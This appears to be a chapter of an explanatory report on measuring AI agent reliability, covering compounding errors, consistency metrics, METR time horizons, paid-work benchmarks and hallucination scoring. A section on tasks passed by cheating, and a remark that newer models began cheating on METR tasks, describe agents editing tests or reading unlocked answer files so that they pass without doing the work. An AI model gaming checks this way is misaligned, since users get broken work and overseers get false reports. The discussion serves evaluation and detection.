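Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish the 100-step task about 90% of the time, even though the two agents would score almost the same on a test of single questions.

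Real agents can notice a mistake and fix it. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *r* is the share of errors that the agent both detects and repairs, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. But repair works only on actions that the agent can undo, so the error-prone agent is the wrong choice for sending payments or deleting files. Checking can also introduce errors: if the agent wrongly "corrects" 0.2% of its sound steps, its chance of finishing falls from 90% to 74%.

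The timing of checks also matters. Suppose an agent doesn't correct its mistakes as it works, but a reliable test can check whether the finished task is right, and the agent gets three tries. If it starts again from step 1 after each failure, it succeeds about 75% of the time. If the test instead runs after every ten steps, with up to three tries at each group of ten, the agent succeeds 99% of the time and does about half as much work. Programming suits agents partly because a programmer's tests can run after every change, while no such test exists for a contract summary.

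There is less evidence on how well agents recover without outside checks, and most of it is old. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business that an agent runs over a long period. Every model in that study had some runs where it went off course and never recovered, and these failures had no clear link to how much text the model could hold at once.

A tester can measure recovery more directly by planting a mistake, such as a wrong total in a half-finished spreadsheet, and seeing how often the agent finds it. This probably overstates recovery a little, because an agent is likely to have more trouble spotting its own mistakes than someone else's.

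### Four dimensions of reliability

A pass rate doesn't measure how much an agent's behaviour varies or how badly it fails. The Princeton framework by Rabanser and colleagues therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Dimension | What the tester asks | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
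| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when wording, tools or data formats change? | Accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to fail? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations |

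All scores range from 0 to 1. If rewording the requests cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to wording is 0.9. If the agent breaks a rule in 4% of runs with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 0.98.

The predictability formula rewards confidence that matches the agent's average success rate and confidence that separates its successes from its failures. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.91, but its confidence can't help a supervisor find the tenth of the work that needs checking. An agent that reports 100% confidence on its successes and 0% on its failures scores 1.

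The consistency dimension also covers how much an agent's actions, their order, and its time and costs vary from run to run. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same procedure every time. Variety is useful for brainstorming, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out the comparison of actions and their order for such tasks.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. When it appeared in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks require an agent to talk to a customer, look up bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

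Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and the researchers used a language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

Overall reliability rose only slightly across two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed a task on one run and solved it on another. They usually chose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

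Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their real success rates, especially for Anthropic's models, but on GAIA, models had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

### When constant failure counts as perfect consistency

The formula (2*p* − 1)² needs careful reading. With five runs it gives these scores for a single task:

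| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from success. Ben the cook, who always ruins the same dish, also scores 1, while Ana, who spoils any dish one time in ten, has a true score of 0.64.

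The consistency score can mislead someone who uses it to track progress. Suppose an agent always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Its successor also always solves the 60, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while consistency falls from 1 to 0.6. The new agent does at least as well on every task, although its results are harder to predict. A buyer who looked only at the consistency score might keep the old agent.

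In the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but a small model that never solves a hard task also gets a perfect consistency score on it. Pass^*k*, the chance that every attempt succeeds, would be zero in that case, so testers should report both measures.

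Five runs is also a small sample. An agent that solves a task half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average by chance. The published paper is the better source for the formula, because four readers found a mistake in the version in an earlier preprint.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) for each, and an AI judge to assess safety. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

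They also answer the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant because a capable enough model will be reliable. They agree that this holds for a model that is always right, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The arithmetic supports them, though less as accuracy rises, because the range of possible consistency scores narrows. Consistency can be anything from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy, but it can't fall below 0.36 at 80% or 0.96 at 99%. A separate consistency score is therefore most useful on hard and long tasks, where agents still fail often.

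### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may do in a single step what another does in ten.

METR has people with relevant skills do the tasks, mostly software and AI engineering, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate usually falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

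*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

When GPT-5 was released, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's time horizons for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish them in minutes. It applies to tasks like METR's and to people like those METR timed, so it doesn't mean that the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. The choice of people matters because a contractor new to a program may take much longer to repair it than its regular maintainer would.

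From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

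The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. A test can locate a horizon only if it includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. METR also had to guess how long many of the longest tasks take humans. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," METR researcher David Rein wrote, as Understanding AI reported.

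Later models made the problem worse. The strongest ones began to exceed the tasks' range or to cheat, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on coding tasks, where a program can check the answer, is therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that requires judgment.

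### What the horizons can and can't support

Several reanalyses find that the trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and if METR had happened to time unusually fast or slow people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and by more for longer tasks.

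Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A stretch of very fast growth on METR's chart might partly reflect models crossing that easier range.

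Changing the tasks also changes the scale. Costa compared seven systems on METR's original test and on version 1.1, and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of roughly 2.3 on the new one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). A chart that joins old measurements to new ones could therefore show an apparent change in the pace of progress caused by the switch in tests.

### From half the time to nearly every time

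Few businesses want an agent that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into stricter ones. In Ord's 2025 model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The horizon at success rate *q* is

*h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5.

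If an agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, its 80% horizon is 10 × 0.322, or about 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is 10 × 0.0145, or 0.145 hours, which is about 9 minutes. This uses the same calculation as the earlier step-by-step one, with minutes in place of steps.

Ord's model fits the general pattern but overestimates the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of 25. For o3, which has a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, it predicts 30 minutes, compared with METR's 20. Margondai and colleagues cite the model for an 80% horizon "roughly four times shorter" than the 50% one, but the model gives a factor of 3.1. Four is closer to the measured ratios of 4.6 for o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

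Here are the horizons for an agent that succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks, under Ord's model and under a METR curve as steep as GPT-5's.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Curve as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

Compared with Ord's model, the flatter curve predicts that agents can do only shorter tasks with high reliability, but that they succeed more often on long tasks, which helps users who can tolerate failures. On 40-hour tasks, it predicts success about 24% of the time, compared with 6% for Ord's model.

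One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. The agent would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 28% success on four-hour tasks, but the agent would succeed on 45%, because most of its successes at that length would come from the easier half. Another explanation is that agents repair some of their mistakes on longer tasks. Overall success rates can't distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs of the same tasks would help.

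The 99% rows are extrapolations from data mostly about much lower success rates. Anyone who needs 99% reliability should test for it on their own tasks rather than calculate it from a published horizon.

### Paid work

Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and a score. Two other tests use work that people are paid to do, and their results look contradictory.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, then compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. In the original 2025 study, which Margondai and colleagues review, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

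The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, gave agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on only 2.5% of the projects.

In GDPval, the agent gets the files and a precise brief, and graders choose the better of two documents, so a flawed report can win if the expert's is worse. In the Remote Labor Index, graders instead judge whether the whole project is good enough to pay for, so one corrupt file or missing scene can make it fail. Its projects also depend far more on pictures, sound and three-dimensional models, and they are longer, averaging about 29 hours of freelance work against about seven hours for a GDPval task. With a constant failure rate per hour of work, an agent that succeeded on 48% of seven-hour tasks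 would succeed on about 5% of 29-hour ones. This is only a rough estimate, since producing the better document isn't the same as finishing a job, but it shows how much of the gap could come from length alone.

Both results are about a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since, so neither is a fair estimate of what systems can do in December 2026. The contrast still matters when quoting newer scores, because an agent can score high on GDPval and still rarely deliver a complete project. Margondai and colleagues add that GDPval's graders often disagreed, and that claims of huge savings leave out the cost of writing the brief and checking the result.

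### How uneven the results are inside one laboratory

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents, which come from real work and not from a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

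| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The other 75% includes tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026) overstates the failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by calling this a 75% failure rate. An earlier OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one such intervention.

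OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of a workload and code for running models made up the rest, the combined success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved. But the September report found that researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the figures would understate the improvement.

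These results are another check on Ord's model. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. The actual figure was 35%. The March figures also fall more slowly than the model predicts, to 13% rather than about 5%. Researchers probably delegate a long task only when it looks suitable, which may explain some of the difference.

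OpenAI's figures are also much lower than METR's horizons might suggest. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model from early 2026, yet in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a real task may depend on an unwritten preference or a colleague's half-finished code. OpenAI also doesn't count a success if the agent needed even one piece of advice. OpenAI's kind of measurement is closer to what an employer needs to predict unsupervised work in a particular office.

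This measure is imprecise. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. If agents do worse on tasks whose results are hard to judge, leaving those cases out raises the success rate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop", weaknesses that a record of completed tasks can miss.

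### Tasks passed by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. If its job is to fix a program, it might edit the test so that it always passes, or find the official answer in a folder that the tester forgot to lock. Passing normally requires ability, but a pass obtained in these ways isn't evidence that the agent can fix the program. An employer who relies on it may get a program that still has the bug and a test that no longer detects it.

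Suppose an agent completes 50 out of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 40. Counting the cheats as passes gives 60%. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is still too generous if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures gives 50%, which is the right figure for reliability because the user didn't get the work they asked for. But 50% may understate capability, since the agent might have managed some of those tasks honestly. To find out, the tester has to close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

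Cheating can distort a time horizon even more than a pass rate. If an agent appears to succeed on half of its 10-hour tasks but cheated in a fifth of those successes, its success rate without cheating is 40%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, its true 50% horizon is then about 6 hours rather than 10.

These corrections depend on detecting cheating. Testers can read the agent's record of its actions, keep the scoring tests where it can't reach them, and compare its score with its score on a second set of tests it never saw. If reviewers catch 80% of cheats and find 10, they probably missed two or three others and counted them as legitimate passes.

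## Hallucination and claims of superintelligence

A model that invents a court case usually leaves no evidence of it, because the false sentence reads just like a true one. This makes it harder to catch than an agent that cheats by editing a test, which leaves evidence in the record of its actions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 for filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The increase is probably due more to wider use of AI, and to judges now checking, than to models getting worse.

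Whether hallucination rules out superintelligence, even in a system that proves theorems, depends on which errors one counts and how often experts make the same ones.

### Invented facts, misread sources and bad reasoning

People use the word "hallucination" for different kinds of error. If a lawyer asks a model for help with a lease, the model might invent a fact, such as a precedent that doesn't exist. It might misreport the document it was given, summarizing the lease as requiring 60 days' notice when it requires 30. Or it might read the 30 days correctly but make a reasoning error and count them wrongly on the calendar.

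Researchers also often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from the model DeepSeek-V3. In the intrinsic example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. In the extrinsic example, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

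The miscounted Ds are closer to a reasoning error than to an intrinsic hallucination, which is how the paper classifies them. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Writing out its working would not help a model produce a birthday it had never learned. It would have to look the date up or decline to answer. A lawyer who wants fewer errors therefore needs to know which kind a model makes, which a combined "hallucination rate" doesn't show.

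### Why published rates conflict

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, is a common measure of invented facts. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. The model has no search engine or other tools, and it is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

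A second model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reply 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four groups, then

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

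Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it leaves out every question the model got right. That is sensible to measure, but most readers would take "hallucinates 50% of the time" to mean something else.

Two hypothetical models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

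| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 20% |
| Omniscience Index | 30 | 40 |

Model A is more accurate, and its error rate is 30%, 33% or 75%, depending on the definition. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong one loses *λ* points, A scores 60 − 30*λ* and B scores 50 − 10*λ*. A scores higher only if *λ* is less than 0.5.

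The hallucination rate can also rise while a model improves. If a new version of A gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2, its rate rises from 75% to 80%, although it makes about a quarter as many errors. Anyone who quotes the rate should also quote the accuracy.

Press reports often blur these distinctions. Voss puts the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience at 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 11%. The lower figure probably belongs to an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate was 4%. Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions in data from the same test, but by the test's definition, 22% would be a share of the questions that Grok didn't get right. Voss's other second-hand figures, including the count of court cases, deserve some caution too.

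Reported hallucination rates conflict partly because different tests measure different failures. The company Vectara's leaderboard tests summaries, so it measures errors against a supplied source. Voss gives its July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those rates can't be compared directly with AA-Omniscience's. Jackson and colleagues also filtered AA-Omniscience's questions to be hard for leading models, so its rates aren't everyday error rates.

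### Recent results, without and with search

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models got more answers right than wrong. The best index was 4.8, and a program that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for version 1.1 of the test, which adds new questions and drops those that had become too easy or were public.

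Claude Opus 5.5 had an index of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If its accuracy is *x*, then *x* − 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.48, so *x* is about 65%. The shares of wrong answers in this table were calculated similarly.

| Model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
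| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Opus and Carbon are a real example of models A and B. Opus gives more right answers, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gains.

OpenAI's newest models have hallucination rates closer to that of Opus. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra on accuracy, so Astra must get at least about as many questions right as Opus. It is therefore wrong on at most about a fifth of all the questions, much less than its 59% hallucination rate might suggest.

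Models that know more don't reliably have lower hallucination rates. From Argon to Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points and the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. In September, on the older questions, accuracy rose by 8 points from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol while the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A model's knowledge and its ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge seem to be partly separate.

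All these models worked from memory. Search lets a model read facts that it never memorized, which can greatly improve its accuracy. When OpenAI released search versions of its models in March 2025, it reported that GPT-4o scored 38% without search and 90% with it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o is long obsolete, but the reason for the gain still holds.

Search adds its own errors. If it finds a page with the answer 95% of the time and the model misreports 5% of those pages, the user gets the right answer about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). In the 5% of cases where the search fails, the model again has to guess or abstain. A link next to the answer is only weak reassurance. Voss describes an October 2026 First Page Sage study in which the citations on the three lowest-ranked AI platforms were wrong more often than the answers. The study also found that platforms that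 more often declined to answer hallucinated less.

### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to imitate a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations and that the usual way of grading models keeps post-training from removing them.

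Kalai and colleagues begin their account of pretraining with a task easier than writing true statements, which is sorting an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can do this at least roughly, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a certain probability can be counted as true. Writing true statements is harder because the model has to avoid all the false alternatives. They prove that a base model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts, minus some correction terms that are usually small.

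A model can learn to sort spellings, because spelling has patterns. Birthdays have none. For them the paper derives a lower limit from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the fish in a catch belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. The formula is

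error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. With *s* = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each. The base model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong, minus *δ*.

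The result then depends on *δ*. Pretraining pushes it towards zero, because a model that imitates text well gives answers about as often as the text does. Post-training doesn't have to keep *δ* small, so it could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead of inventing a date. But post-training does not always improve calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

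The paper blames the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never lowers the score. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Students bluff on exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that making up facts, such as someone's birthday, is embarrassing.

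This explanation is plausible, but the paper argues from incentives and doesn't test it by training a model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete on right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet their recent models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%. Shared incentives can't explain that range, so the companies' post-training choices must also matter a great deal.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

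Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer is right with probability *q* expects

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *q* is greater than *t*.

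For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model is 95% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At 90%, the expected score is zero. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain, although the guess would earn 0.8 points on average under ordinary grading. This is the same rule as for running a system unattended, with the benefit of a correct result set to 1. Some human exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

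The choice of *t* can reverse a ranking. Here are the total scores of models A and B if they keep their original answers. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

| Confidence target | Penalty | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −30 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | −40 | 0 |

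AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. At a penalty of 9, Claude Opus 5.5's October answers would score about −90 per 100 questions, below the 0 for answering "I don't know" to every question. Gemini 4 Carbon's would score about 16 and Gemini 4 Argon's about 29.

That comparison is a little unfair to Opus, because the instructions asked for confidence without specifying how much. One developer may have trained its model to treat better than even odds as confident, and another may have trained for near certainty. The results therefore reflect both that choice and the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating the confidence target would help to separate the two. A tester could run the same model at *t* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9 and check whether the answers it drops at the higher target are mostly wrong. If it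 drops right and wrong answers in equal proportion, it has become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing them.

### Whether the remedy works

Some influential tests have begun to change. Artificial Analysis now lets models decline to answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Since October, Artificial Analysis has given accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its main index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination 5%.

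Hallucination makes up 5% of the index, which can be enough to affect the top rankings. If that component is simply 100 minus the hallucination rate, the 39-point difference between Carbon and Opus is worth about two points on the index. Carbon took first place in October with 59 points to 58, so it would probably not have led without that component. A month earlier, lower hallucination had helped Argon score 23 points above Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place in November with a hallucination rate of 59%, so a model that guesses a lot can still do very well on the index.

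None of this is a controlled test, since developers change many things between models and rarely publish what they rewarded in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, an experiment on small models that Damani and colleagues published in 2025, shortly before Kalai and colleagues' paper, provides better evidence. They trained models to state their confidence and added a reward for stating it accurately. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but it may not hold for leading models. The experiment also changed the training reward directly, so it doesn't show that changing public leaderboards would lead developers to change their training rewards.

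### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of the singleton result, one of several theorems that seem to rule out a complete remedy for hallucination. This version applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and it doesn't cover a model that has learned to abstain.

The definitions in that work are also unusual. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its framework has no ordinary notion of truth. A "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a new and correct proof of an old conjecture is a hallucination. A superintelligence would have to hallucinate in this sense constantly, since it would be of little use if it only repeated its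 sources.

*Hallucination Is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, makes a different argument. It lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the "correct" answers so that the first question's answer is one the first model doesn't output, the second question's answer is one that neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

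The proof is valid, but its facts are chosen to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that a real model must be wrong about real birthdays or court cases. The proof would apply equally to a person whose answers a computer could reproduce. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, because it allows only one correct output for each question.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. An AI system can give the same reply to problems that are too hard for any computer. For example, even a superhuman AI may be unable to break a strong code, but it can admit that it doesn't know what the coded message says.

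The counterexample settles the logical question, but hardly anyone would want to use the program. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So a system can always avoid errors by abstaining more, but none of these results guarantees that it can abstain only when it would have been wrong, which is the skill people want from an expert.

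### Can a system that invents facts be superintelligent?

One argument against calling such a system superintelligent is that its abilities aren't broad enough. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, treats knowing when to ask for help as a prerequisite for generality. Gary Marcus, who has criticized language models' hallucinations for years, requires an AGI to be at least as reliable as people. If exceeding people in every domain includes knowing what one doesn't know, a model clearly falls short when it gives wrong answers to half of the questions it can't get right, instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

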